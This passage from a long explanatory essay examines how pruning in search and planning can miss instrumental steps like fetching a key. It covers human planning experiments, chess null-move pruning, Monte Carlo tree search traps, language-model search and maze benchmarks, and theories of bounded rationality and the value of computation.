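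The studies used different standards too. The pruning groups differed in how much money they lost by avoiding a large loss, while the clicking experiments also counted the cost of searching. If looking further ahead takes enough effort, stopping at a large loss may be reasonable even when it sometimes loses money.

Models of efficient search can reproduce some of the behaviour in the six-box task. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a planner that searches where more planning is most likely to help and uses values remembered from experience for the branches it does not examine. Huys and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2012 by using remembered values in place of the parts of the tree that people had pruned. This did not improve their model, which is some evidence against that explanation of their results.

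The two sets of findings are compatible if people adapt their search to their surroundings but their tendency to stop at large losses adapts more slowly or not at all. A direct test would put large gains behind large losses in a clicking task and vary how much participants had to remember. If participants clicked past the losses when the payoffs were on the screen but stopped at them when they had to remember the payoffs, memory would be the likely cause of the stopping.

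### Larger games and recent work

*Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (2025) reports another kind of pruning, in which participants tended to ignore unlikely results when planning. They steered a spaceship between planets for three moves, and could choose a move with a certain result or one with three possible results, the most likely of which had a probability of 90 or 50 per cent. Older adults planned fewer steps ahead than younger ones, but the study found no clear difference in how much the two groups pruned unlikely branches.

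Most earlier tasks were small enough for people to search completely, according to *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025). Board games are a harder test. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* (2022) studied how people look for a winning move in a game won by getting a certain number of pieces in a row. Players narrowed their search by scoring possible moves and concentrating on those that continued from their own previous move, which the study calls a "shutter". Players with a narrower shutter were more likely to overlook their opponent's winning moves, but in simulations a narrow shutter was still the best strategy under most conditions.

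*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), describes similar work on 4-in-a-row, which is played on a 4-by-9 board and has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. The model that researchers use to predict people's moves drops branches that look poor. It also randomly ignores some patterns on the board, to simulate lapses of attention. Stronger players plan further ahead and overlook fewer patterns. A player who overlooks a pattern can therefore miss a winning move that they would otherwise have examined.

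The review also covers a study of 12.5 million online chess games. Players spent more time on positions where a computer's deeper search improved the choice of move, and the tendency was stronger among better players. This suggests that people outside the laboratory also put in more effort where it helps, but thinking time does not show which moves a player considered. Kuperwajs and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results of constrained laboratory studies hold in freer settings.

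### What is missing for steps like fetching a key

In the six-box task, the move most like fetching a key is from box 6 to box 1, which loses 20 and makes the large gain available. People usually made this move when it was useful, so they can plan through a small loss to a reward one step later, at least when they have practised the moves. They also often made it when it was useless, like the agent in the key example that values keys to empty cupboards.

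Fetching a key usually requires noticing an option that nobody has pointed out. The laboratory tasks removed most of this difficulty, because the six-box task offered two buttons at every step and the clicking tasks displayed every route. A person who searches a displayed tree well may still fail to think of buying a replacement key. In the study by Correa and colleagues, people chose their own subgoals, which is closer to noticing an option unprompted, but these subgoals were places on a route, and visiting one did not unlock anything.

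The tasks were also short, with at most eight moves in the six-box task and usually three to five in the others, so they cannot show how often people leave out a necessary step in a plan that lasts for weeks. Over that time, people may forget why they wanted the key or find that someone else has taken it. They can also write the plan down, ask for advice and revise it along the way, which might prevent some of these errors.

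A better test would include a useful object, such as the key to a locked chest, among many useless ones and let participants discover what it does. The experimenter could vary the price of the key and the value of the chest's contents, and record whether participants inspect both the key and the chest before deciding whether to buy the key. A participant who never inspects the chest has not examined the plan of buying the key to open it, while one who inspects the chest and still doesn't buy the key may have considered the plan and rejected it.

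## Testing for pruning errors in planning programs and language models

A programmer can test a cut by running the same planner twice from the same state, once with the cut and once without it. If the evaluation function and depth stay the same, any difference between the two choices comes from the cut. The loss is the full search's value for its own choice minus its value for the pruned search's choice. Repeating the test over many states shows how often the two searches agree and how large the loss is on average.

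The test compares pruned search with a full search to a fixed depth, as in Pinto and Fern's measure of regret, so it can't detect better plans beyond that depth. It also requires a problem small enough to search fully, where a planner has the least need to prune.

### What average agreement hides

*HoopMind* (Gong, Guo and Ding, 2026) reports such a test for a program that recommends plays to the attacking team in basketball. The player with the ball can shoot, drive in one of three directions or pass to one of four teammates, and the program looks two steps ahead. It first calculates the expected points from shooting immediately. It then ranks the other seven actions by a quick, optimistic guess at what each could lead to, and examines only the top few. It stops sooner if the next guess is clearly below the best value found so far. This resembles branch and bound, but nobody has proved that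 the guesses are never too low, so the program could discard the best action.

Gong and colleagues compared three settings with a full two-step search on 300 random states. The last column shows the average loss divided by the share of states in which the choices differed, on the assumption that there was no loss in the other states.

| Actions examined besides shooting | Search saved | Same choice as full search | Average loss in points | Average loss where choices differed |
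|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4 | 65.8% | 85.0% | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| At most 5 | 55.0% | 91.3% | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| At most 6 | 43.4% | 97.0% | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The finished program examines at most six. It chose differently from the full search in 9 of the 300 states, losing an average of roughly 0.03 points each time. This is small compared with the 0.45-point gap in the paper's example, where a contested three-point shot is worth 0.79 points and a drive and a pass would be worth 1.24. But the published averages don't show whether all nine losses were similar or whether eight of the choices were almost ties and the ninth lost 0.3 points.

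High agreement can also mean that the test contained few difficult states. Suppose an agent with a three-step limit enters 100 rooms, of which 97 contain only a coin and three also contain the chest, door and key. It agrees with a full search in 97 per cent of the rooms but misses the chest in the other three. A better test would include many states where pruning is likely to remove the best action, and would report the largest loss as well as the average.

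### Null-move pruning in chess

Chess programmers have long tested their programs on collections of difficult positions. They have used this method to test null-move pruning, which became popular in the early 1990s. Before examining a player's moves, the program lets that player pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and runs a shallower search from there. If the player still scores at least beta, the score the opponent can already hold that player to, the program drops the position without examining any real moves, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well as passing.

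The assumption is false in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. Suppose beta is 2, passing would score 3, and every legal move scores −1 or less. The program treats the position as worth at least 2 to the player to move, who is losing. The quiet move that created the zugzwang therefore looks like a mistake by the opponent, and the program rejects it. That move is an instrumental step, since it may gain nothing except forcing the other player to move. Zugzwang is rare in the middle of a game but fairly common in endings with only kings and pawns, so programs usually disable the cut there.

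The shallower search can also miss a threat because of the horizon effect. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, measured such errors on positions with a known forced checkmate, so they knew the right answer without a full search. They left out positions where either side had only a king and pawns, so zugzwang probably caused few of the errors.

| Search after the pass | Mates in four found (of 434) | Mates in five found (of 353) | Positions examined in a separate ten-ply test |
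|---|---|---|---|
| Depth reduced by 1 | 433 | 347 | 11.0 billion |
| Depth reduced by 2 | 385 | 292 | 1.9 billion |
| Depth reduced by 3 | 379 | 286 | 0.9 billion |
| Depth reduced by 3, with verification | 431 | 340 | 1.4 billion |

With verification, the program no longer stops searching a position as soon as passing gives a good score. Instead, it examines the real moves to one ply less than planned. If none of them scores well enough, the position is a zugzwang, and the program searches it again at the original depth. This reduced missed mates in five from 67 to 13, while the program still examined far fewer positions than with the most cautious setting.

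The verified version scored 68.5 points in 100 games against an ordinary version that reduced the depth by 2. But in *Null-moves and zugzwang*, a discussion on a chess programmers' forum, one programmer reported that verification made a program 15 to 20 Elo points weaker. On the Elo rating scale for players, a loss of that size lowers the expected score against an equal opponent from 50 per cent to about 47. According to the discussion, verification would also solve some zugzwang positions the program was getting wrong, so a programmer who looked only at game results would leave those errors in place.

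### Traps in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, records the result, and updates the average result of every move on that line. In UCT, a common version, the program picks the move with the highest value of

average result + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of times it has visited the position and n is the number of times it has tried that move. The second term grows slowly for neglected moves, so UCT never drops a move permanently and would find the best one eventually. When time is short, though, it may leave most of a neglected branch unexamined, which has the same effect as pruning.

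Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, tested UCT on chess traps. A trap is a position, reached by a single bad move, from which the opponent can force a quick win. A full six-ply search always finds what they call a level-5 trap, and a full eight-ply search finds a level-7 trap. Such traps are common in grandmaster games. In a set of 200, about 12 per cent of the positions after 47 ply contained a trap of level 5 or lower.

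On their scale, a certain loss scores −1 and a certain win +1, so a move into a trap should score −1. Given about the same amount of search as a full search needed, UCT scored one level-5 trap at −0.066, close to the −0.056 it gave its top-ranked move. Ramanujan and colleagues then started UCT inside the traps and let it examine ten times as many positions as the full search. It recognised a level-3 trap, but its score for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15, and it found the level-7 trap only in some runs. Most of the opponent's possible lines let the player escape, so UCT's average score stays close to zero until it concentrates on the winning line. In the level-5 trap, UCT instead spent nearly 70 per cent of its time looking deeper than it needed to.

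Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem that can keep UCT from finding the best reward almost indefinitely. At each step, the agent can stop or continue. With four steps, stopping at the first gives a reward of 0.75, at the second 0.5, at the third 0.25 and at the fourth 0, while continuing to the end gives 1. Each step towards the best reward lowers the reward for stopping, so UCT keeps stopping early.

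Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an error in the original proof. For a version of UCT that explores more, they showed that the number of tries needed to find the best reward in a problem of D steps is at least 2 to the power 2^k, where

k = ⌊D − 2 − 4 log₂ D⌋

For 32 steps, k is 10 and the agent needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ tries, which is more than 10³⁰⁰. Checking every path would take about 4 billion tries. The paper's example gives more than 10¹⁰⁰ tries for 25 steps, but the formula gives 65,536. The example seems to use natural logarithms by mistake. The result does not apply to a program that avoids repeating finished lines when outcomes are certain.

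Orseau and Munos proved a similar result for the search used in AlphaZero, a game-playing program, assuming that it initially has no preference between the two actions. In practice, AlphaZero uses a trained neural network to suggest promising moves, and it reached a superhuman level at chess. The 2010 experiments therefore no longer show how well Monte Carlo tree search can play chess. Simpler changes can also help with traps. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that choosing more sensible moves when playing out a line was enough to handle them in the board game Breakthrough. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review, describes programs that add a shallow full search to catch them. Plain UCT still has this weakness, and *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) presents a family of games in which UCT-style planners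 can choose worse moves when they search more.

### Language models that score partial solutions

Programs can also use language models to search. The models propose and score several next steps, and the program continues from those with the highest scores. It usually cannot return to a step it has dropped, so one bad score may leave it unable to reach any solution.

*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a pruning error in Game24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. With the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, the model gives a score of 82 to a step that leaves 7, 8 and 12, 80 to one that leaves 7, 8 and 2, and 76 to dividing 8 by 8, which leaves 4, 7 and 1. Of these steps, only the last can lead to a solution, because 4 × (7 − 1) = 24, but a program that keeps the two highest-scoring steps discards it.

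If the scoring errors were random, averaging several scores would reduce them. Qian and colleagues tested this on 24 problems of finding the shortest route through 50 cities. At points where the best next city was not the nearest one, the model gave the best city an average rank of 5.11, whether it scored each option once or 16 times. Even with 16 scores, keeping only the top four options removed the best city at 64.4 per cent of these points and the best route in all 24 problems.

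Their method, PAC-CF, drops options according to how far they score below the highest-scoring option instead of keeping a fixed number. Suppose the model's average score for an option can differ from its true value by up to L, however often it scores the option. Two such errors can make equal options look 2L apart, so the program should drop an option only if the observed gap is larger than 2L. The errors can also hide 2L of a real difference, so the program is certain to drop a worse option under this rule only if the true difference is more than 4L.

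In practice, nobody knows L, so Qian and colleagues measure how large a gap the program should tolerate:

1. They run the original search on practice problems without the new filter and record the scores.
2. Afterwards, a checker identifies which options led to a valid solution.
3. At each point where there was such an option, they subtract the score of the best one from the highest score overall. They keep the largest gap from each problem.
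4. They sort these gaps and choose a limit that covers 95 per cent of problems. With 99 practice problems, this is the 95th smallest gap.

The program then drops any option that trails the leader's score by more than this limit. In the Game24 example, the gap is 82 − 76 = 6, so the program keeps the solution if the limit is at least 6.

Pruning with PAC-CF is risky, but the risk is measured. On new problems of the same kind, the filter has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping a working option at every point where the original search had one, assuming that search finds a working option somewhere. The guarantee covers the path taken by the original search, but the search may take a different path once the filter starts dropping options. It also protects only some valid solution, which may not be the best one.

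Qian and colleagues tested the filter on Game24, a blocks-world benchmark and a tool-use benchmark, using five search programs and limits of 100 to 500 model requests per problem. On average, it reduced requests by 6 to 9 per cent. Average performance rose by 1.1 points at a limit of 100 and 0.2 at a limit of 500, and the gain was statistically clear only at limits of 100 and 200. Pruning can improve results under a tight limit because it leaves more requests for promising options. Success rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points on the blocks-world problems but fell by 1.0 to 1.8 on Game24. With one search program and a limit of 100, the filter nearly halved the requests on Game24 but lowered success by three points.

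*CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe cut instead. When a partial solution fails, a checker identifies the earlier decisions that conflict. The program goes back to the latest of these and avoids that combination from then on. On graph-colouring problems with 30 variables, this reduced the median number of checks by 39.8 per cent compared with undoing the most recent decisions first. The method never removes a valid solution if the checker is correct and the model proposes every possible step. The second condition is hard to meet with a language model. If the model never proposes fetching a key, for example, the search cannot consider that step, even if the checker is correct.

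### Locked doors and keys

Several studies test language models on problems like the key example. In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) gave models a written description of rooms, locked doors and keys, and asked for a complete route. Only one path connects any two rooms, so there is little to search. The chance of success fell with the number of actions L, roughly as

success = e^(−L/L₀)

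where L₀ measures how long a task the model can handle. It was 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which implies 37 per cent success on tasks of 86 actions and 14 per cent on tasks twice as long. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it was 1.6. Success also fell as the number of locked doors increased. GPT-5, which came out while they were finishing the paper, showed the same decline with length.

Some of the failed routes left out a necessary key. Others jumped between unconnected rooms, which suggests that the model was not tracking the map correctly. The cause of a missing key is unclear, because the model may have considered fetching it and later written as though it already had it. The models had to write the whole route without seeing the result of any action, so they had to keep track of every door and key themselves.

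Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, changing one part of the task at a time. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each tried 15 mazes containing objects such as keys, doors, switches and gates. The table shows their combined results.

| Version of the task | Solved (of 45 attempts) |
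|---|---|
| One action at a time, with pictures and a text description of the current state | 27 |
| The same, with an explanation of how each object works | 25 |
| The same as the first row, with extended thinking | 30 |
| Several actions at a time | 20 |
| The whole plan at once | 11 |
| One action at a time, without the text description | 5 |

Removing the text description reduced the number of solutions from 27 to 5, although the mazes required the same steps. Most of the extra failures must therefore have occurred because the models had trouble reading or tracking the state. Models also did much worse when they wrote the whole plan at once than when they chose one action at a time, so seqBench's scores probably understate what models can do when they see the result of each action.

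In the main test, the same models tried 50 other mazes using only pictures and succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts. In Claude's failed attempts, 91 per cent of the last 30 actions were moves into walls, which looks more like losing track of the state than overlooking a key. The models opened 15 doors with keys, and Kimi solved one maze that required two keys in sequence. But they failed all 105 attempts at mazes with a switch-operated gate. A model stood on a working switch in 38 of these attempts, yet the models flipped only two switches in the whole test.

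Each key had the same colour as its door, but nothing in the pictures showed what a switch did. The models could have found out by trying the switch, so they may have failed to consider an experiment whose only benefit was information. They may also have failed to recognise the switch. Guruprasad and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test other unfamiliar objects to rule out a problem with how this one looked.

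Even a small model can fetch a necessary key when it is given the rules and a clear view of the state. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a small maze in text, explained the key and the door, and let it choose one move at a time. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves went towards the key.

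Household tasks have many more objects and preconditions. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) checked kitchen plans from six language models against a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. At most 17 per cent of any model's plans were free of errors. The errors include hidden hazards and irreversible mistakes as well as missing preconditions, so this figure does not measure how often models leave out a necessary step. In an example from *SAGE* (2026), a plan leaves out the step of opening the fridge before taking out a potato. A program checks each action's preconditions, finds the error, and has the model rewrite only the part of the plan that failed. This can restore the missing step whether the model never considered it or wrongly treated the fridge as already open.

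To tell these causes apart, an experimenter could first give the model an accurate description of the state after every action. If the model then opens the fridge or fetches the key, it had probably failed to track the state. If it still omits the step, the experimenter could explain what the object does, and then include the step in a list of available actions. A model that succeeds only after seeing the list probably had not considered the step.

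None of the maze tests offers a smaller reward, like the coin, that needs no key. A model either reaches the goal or fails, so the results do not show how often it would settle for such a reward. Adding one would let researchers measure regret as well as success.

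## Judging whether the pruning was reasonable

Regret measures the value an agent lost by missing the best plan, but not the computation it saved by not looking for that plan. An agent that takes the coin may have a badly designed search, or it may be following a sensible rule that happens to fail in this room. To tell which, we have to consider how much computation the search uses as well as the value of the action it chooses.

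### The value of computation

The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's final choice, minus a penalty for the resources it uses. *Learning to select computations* (2017) traces the idea to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's work in 1991. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and take the action that looks best.

Suppose the agent in the key example has looked three steps ahead. It knows that it can unlock the door, but it hasn't worked out whether the chest is behind it, and it gives this a probability of p. If the chest is there, the key plan is worth 6, which is 5 more than the coin. A fourth step of search would settle the question at a cost of 0.5. If the agent would otherwise take the coin, the value of the fourth step is

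5p − 0.5

which is positive when p is above 0.1. At p = 0.3, the step is worth 1. At p = 0.05, it is worth −0.25, and the agent is right to take the coin without looking, even if the chest turns out to be there.

When p is above 0.5, the agent would go for the chest without looking, because 10p − 4 is then more than the coin's 1. The fourth step is useful here because it might save a wasted trip. Its value is 5(1 − p) − 0.5, which is negative when p is above 0.9. The fourth step is therefore worth taking only when p is between 0.1 and 0.9, where its result is likely enough to change the agent's choice.

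Thinking about whatever is most uncertain can be a poor use of time. Suppose an agent has to guess whether each of two facts is true. The first is as likely to be true as false, and a wrong guess means a loss of 0.01. The second has a 0.1 probability of being true, and a wrong guess means a loss of 1. Working out the first gives the agent more information but reduces its expected loss by only 0.005, while working out the second reduces it by 0.1. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) uses an example of this kind to prove that choosing the most informative computation can be worse than the best choice by an arbitrarily large factor.

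An agent can also misjudge computations by valuing them one at a time. Suppose it has looked only two steps ahead, p is 0.3, and looking at each further step subtracts 0.5 from its payoff. If it looks at the third step, it learns only that the key opens the door, which isn't enough to change its choice, so looking at that step alone is worth −0.5. Looking at both the third and fourth steps subtracts 1 but adds an expected 1.5. Looking at the third step is itself an instrumental step, so an agent that values each computation separately will skip it.

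Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, note that this one-at-a-time rule tends to stop too early, because changing the agent's choice often takes more than one computation. They prove that the rule never continues when the best rule would stop. They also prove that the best rule performs, on average, no more computations than the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation, which in the example is 1.5 ÷ 0.5, or three.

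The limit applies only to the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes, and each simulation takes the same small amount of time. Whenever its simulated successes and failures are equal, it knows no more than it did at the start, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too. An unlucky agent can therefore spend more time on a decision than the decision is worth, even if it follows the best possible rule.

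### Choosing how deep to plan

Hay and colleagues treat thinking as a planning problem. The state is the set of results the agent has computed so far, and at each step the agent can perform another computation or stop. Each computation carries a penalty, and stopping yields the expected utility of the action that then looks best. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, by Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, used this approach to find the best way to search a small tree. People's searches achieved 86.8 per cent of the highest possible value of computation.

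In *Planning to plan*, Kuperwajs and Ma (2021) consider how many steps an agent should look ahead. Searching deeper leads to higher expected rewards but takes more computation. In their model, the agent uses Bayesian inference to choose a depth. They wanted a method for new and complex tasks, where they considered it impractical to rely on rules of thumb or past experience.

Each extra step of search usually takes much more computation than the last. With ten actions at each state, the third step of a full search adds 1,000 states, the fourth 10,000 and the fifth 100,000. If examining a state subtracts 0.00005 from the agent's net gain, these steps subtract 0.05, 0.5 and 5. A possible gain of 5 would justify the third step only if its probability were above 0.01, and the fourth only if it were above 0.1. It could never justify the fifth, because even a certain gain of 5 would only equal the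 amount subtracted. The agent's estimate of the possible gain would have to change about tenfold to move the best depth limit by one step, so a fixed limit can be reasonable across many different rooms.

One can also defend a pruning rule by finding assumptions under which it would be the best rule. Tuisov does this for weighted A*, which extends the plan with the lowest g + wh, where g is the plan's cost so far, h is its estimated remaining cost, and w is a weight. Tuisov assumes that the agent already has a complete plan and will stop after examining one more unfinished plan, that examining a plan reveals the lowest total cost it could lead to, that every examination takes the same amount of computation, and that the errors in the estimates follow the same pattern for every plan. Under these assumptions, the plan with the lowest g + wh is the most valuable one to examine. The assumption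 about errors fails in Briefcaseworld, where FF's estimate becomes less accurate with every object in the briefcase.

### Ranking programs instead of actions

A search rule affects many decisions, so judging it by one of them can be unfair. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares several standards of rationality. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, which no real agent can manage in a complex world because computation takes time. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually find the action that was best when it started thinking, so a chess program could satisfy it while taking 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. Metalevel rationality requires the agent to think in the best possible way about each decision, but working out how to do that also takes time and is often harder than making the decision.

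Russell and Subramanian propose ranking programs instead, because a program produces both the agent's thinking and its actions, and is the thing that a designer controls. An agent has bounded optimality if it runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

where M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments the agent might face. V is the program's expected utility across those environments, weighted by their probabilities. If slow thinking makes the agent miss a deadline, the result is a lower V, so the formula needs no separate term for the cost of thinking.

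Some program always meets this standard, because a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 67 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs it could run. At least one of these has the best expected results against a given group of chess players, though nobody knows which.

A small example from the paper shows why the best program can look wrong on a particular occasion. An agent can use three methods of deciding. The first takes 2 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and has 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has 0.7. If the deadline is always at 10 seconds, the agent should use the slowest method. But if the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in those 10 seconds, the slowest method finishes in time only 30 per cent of the time, for an average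 of 0.21. Running the 2-second method and then the 5-second one averages

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

which is the best the agent can do. On an occasion when the deadline comes at the very end, this program still settles for 0.5 when it had time to get 0.7.

Russell and Subramanian constructed boundedly optimal programs only for very simple agents, and expected strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve with a larger choice of programs. They therefore defined a looser, asymptotic version. A program l meets it if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n above n₀,

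V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here n is the complexity of the environment, V* is a program's worst result in environments of that complexity, and kM is the same machine with k times the speed or memory. The program would match any rival if it ran on kM, and the same k must be enough however complex the environments become. A similar definition uses the average result instead of the worst.

The looser version helps distinguish a shortage of computing power from a poor method. Suppose the agent has a deadline and the rooms contain longer and longer chains of locked doors. With ten actions at each state, a forward search needs ten times as much computation for every extra step. Suppose another program can work backwards through the same chains with only a little more computation per door. Then no fixed k will let the forward search keep up, so its method is at fault. An agent that works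 backwards and runs out of time on the longest chains may only need a faster machine.

### When the best program takes the worse action

In *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, Christopher King (2025) makes the same point about single actions. One could define a rational agent as one that follows the policy with the highest expected utility, or as one that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. These definitions are equivalent for an agent with unlimited computing power, because the Bellman equation implies that the best policy takes a best action in every state. A bounded agent can only follow policies it can compute, and there may be no such policy that always takes the best action. King concludes that only a whole policy can be boundedly rational.

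King's example uses SHA-3, a hash function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to recover it. The agent sees an output and has to guess how many times the letter e appears in the input. The input has 128 characters, each one of 16 possible digits and letters, so the average is 8. (King gives 32, apparently by dividing the 512 bits of the input by 16.) In the case King shows, the answer is 10, so guessing 10 is the best action. But no program can store the answers for more than a tiny fraction of outputs, so the best program probably guesses the average every time.

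A commenter objected that several inputs can have the same SHA-3 output, so there may be no single correct answer. Someone replied by suggesting a random permutation, which matches every output to exactly one input. This removes the problem, although King left the formal proof to the reader.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a simpler example. The reward for one option is the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, and the reward for the other is 0.6. An agent that cannot predict the digit better than chance should take the 0.6. If the digit is 1, the agent's regret is 0.4, but no program it could run would reliably do better on digits like this.

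Limited memory can have the same effect. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a version of Bellman's principle, that a policy which is best at the start remains best at every later point. The principle holds when the agent can use any policy, but it can fail when the agent's memory is limited. The paper discusses the absent-minded driver, a game theory puzzle in which a driver cannot tell two motorway exits apart or remember passing the first. Suppose taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver carries on with probability q at each exit, the expected utility is 4q(1 − q) + q², which is highest at q = 2/3. Leaving is the best action at the second exit, but a driver who reaches it under the best policy leaves only a third of the time.

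An action worse than an available alternative is therefore weak evidence against the program that chose it. Whether to call the action itself rational is a separate question. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes a person who will book the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference and meets a few other conditions. This person passes up an excellent $100 room six miles away and ends up with a barely satisfactory one for close to $150. Simon called behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

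Thorstad thinks this excuses too much. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad argues that they may have made a reasonable decision about how carefully to check, but that their reasoning and answer were still wrong. The solution is to judge the action, the deliberation and the choice of how to deliberate separately. In the key example, taking the coin can be the wrong action even if the search that led to it was the right one to use.

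### The regress objection

Deciding how much to think also takes thought. In Thorstad's example, a person deciding how much to save for retirement could first choose a method for working this out, and before that a method for choosing the method, and so on. If every choice required an earlier one, the person would never save anything.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2017) argues in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* that there is a problem even at the first level. Whatever action a calculation recommends, the agent could have taken it directly and avoided the utility lost by calculating. In the key example, an agent that searches and then goes for the chest gets 5.5, while one that goes straight there gets 6. By this reasoning, an agent that maximises expected utility should never do a calculation that itself uses up utility.

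An agent can use this argument only if it already knows what the calculation will recommend. Suppose it thinks the chest is there with probability 0.3. Taking the coin is worth 1, and going for the chest without looking is worth −1. Searching first is worth

0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 − 0.5 = 2

because the result tells the agent which of the other two options is better. Schwarz's proof assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the facts that determine which option is better. This is reasonable for a logically omniscient agent, which already knows what it would calculate, but not for the agent in this example.

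Schwarz accepts that the argument shows the need for a different model of bounded agents, but sees a further problem with calculating the value of searching. The calculation assumes that the agent should maximise expected utility. This is no longer clear if the agent is unsure of what follows from its own beliefs, because such an agent breaks the standard rules of probability.

Another reply is that agents choose between methods, such as calculating or trusting their instincts, rather than between calculating and acting. Schwarz doubts this, because if an agent can choose a method without first choosing a method for making that choice, it should also be able to choose an action directly.

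Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it applies to the whole program, including any part that decides how much to think. The program doesn't have to work out that it is the best one. A designer may have chosen it, or it may have developed through training or evolution. For agents that do reflect on their own thinking, Thorstad replies that each level is an ordinary decision with its own best answer, and that people probably face only the first few levels. Thinking about thinking soon takes more effort than its benefits justify, so at some level the best answer is not to deliberate.

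The regress remains a practical problem for anyone judging the agent. Tuisov notes that the exact value of a computation is generally intractable to calculate, because it depends on all the computations that might follow. A judge can therefore usually only compare the agent's rule with a few alternatives. Finding one that does better on the same machine shows that the agent's rule was not the best, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it was.

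### The triviality objection

The opposite worry is that every agent passes the test and so counts as boundedly rational. Pallavi Sudhir (2024), in *The Kernel of Meaning in Property Rights*, describes bounded rationality as doing one's best with the methods of calculation one has. But an agent's program is a collection of such methods, including the one that picks its actions, so by this definition every program does the best it can.

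This follows only if we treat the program as one of the agent's limits. Russell and Subramanian treat only the machine as a limit and compare all the programs it could run, so most programs fail. Every agent meets the first standard, because none does worse than the program it already has, but hardly anyone would match the best program that a human brain could run. For most purposes, it is more useful to choose a standard in between and compare the agent's rule with others that the agent or its designer could realistically have adopted.

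The judge also has to specify the agent's goal and environment in advance. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some combination of goal and environment, so a judge who chose these afterwards could justify any such policy.

Pallavi Sudhir suspects that the answer has something to do with learning, and Oesterheld and colleagues develop a standard of this kind. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and estimates its reward each time. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent must meet two conditions:

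1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it, and goes on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall well short of the promises.

Suppose the agent repeatedly enters a room where the original key is missing, and always takes the coin and expects 1. Under one hypothesis, the agent should buy a replacement and will earn 3. The agent has to test this hypothesis, and finds that it is accurate. It can then no longer reject the hypothesis, so it has to raise its estimate to at least 3, and the first condition requires it to earn that much on average. The standard therefore rules out an agent that takes the coin forever.

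We cannot use this standard to judge whether an agent was reasonable in a particular room. It specifies what the agent must eventually learn but sets no deadline, and it covers only hypotheses in the agent's set. If none of those hypotheses involves buying a replacement, the agent can meet the standard while always taking the coin.

### Checking a particular case

Judging a missed key requires knowing what range of problems the rule was meant for. In the earlier test, 97 of the 100 rooms contain only a coin, and three also contain a chest behind a locked door. An agent that looks three steps ahead has a regret of 5 in each of the three rooms with a chest, or 0.15 on average across all 100. A fourth step of search would remove this regret but subtract 0.5 from the agent's reward in every room, leaving it worse off on average.

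If the chest appeared in more than ten of the rooms, the fourth step would be worthwhile. The judgment therefore depends on which rooms are counted, since the rule looks unreasonable if they all have chests but reasonable if enough of them are empty. The fair test uses the mix of rooms that the designer, or the agent's own experience, gave reason to expect. If the agent has since moved somewhere with many locked chests, the rule may have been sensible when the agent adopted it, and the mistake was not revising it.

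The average has to include rare but large losses. If each chest were worth 1,000, the regret would be 995 in three rooms out of 100, or almost 30 on average. Skipping the search to save 0.5 would then be a serious mistake.

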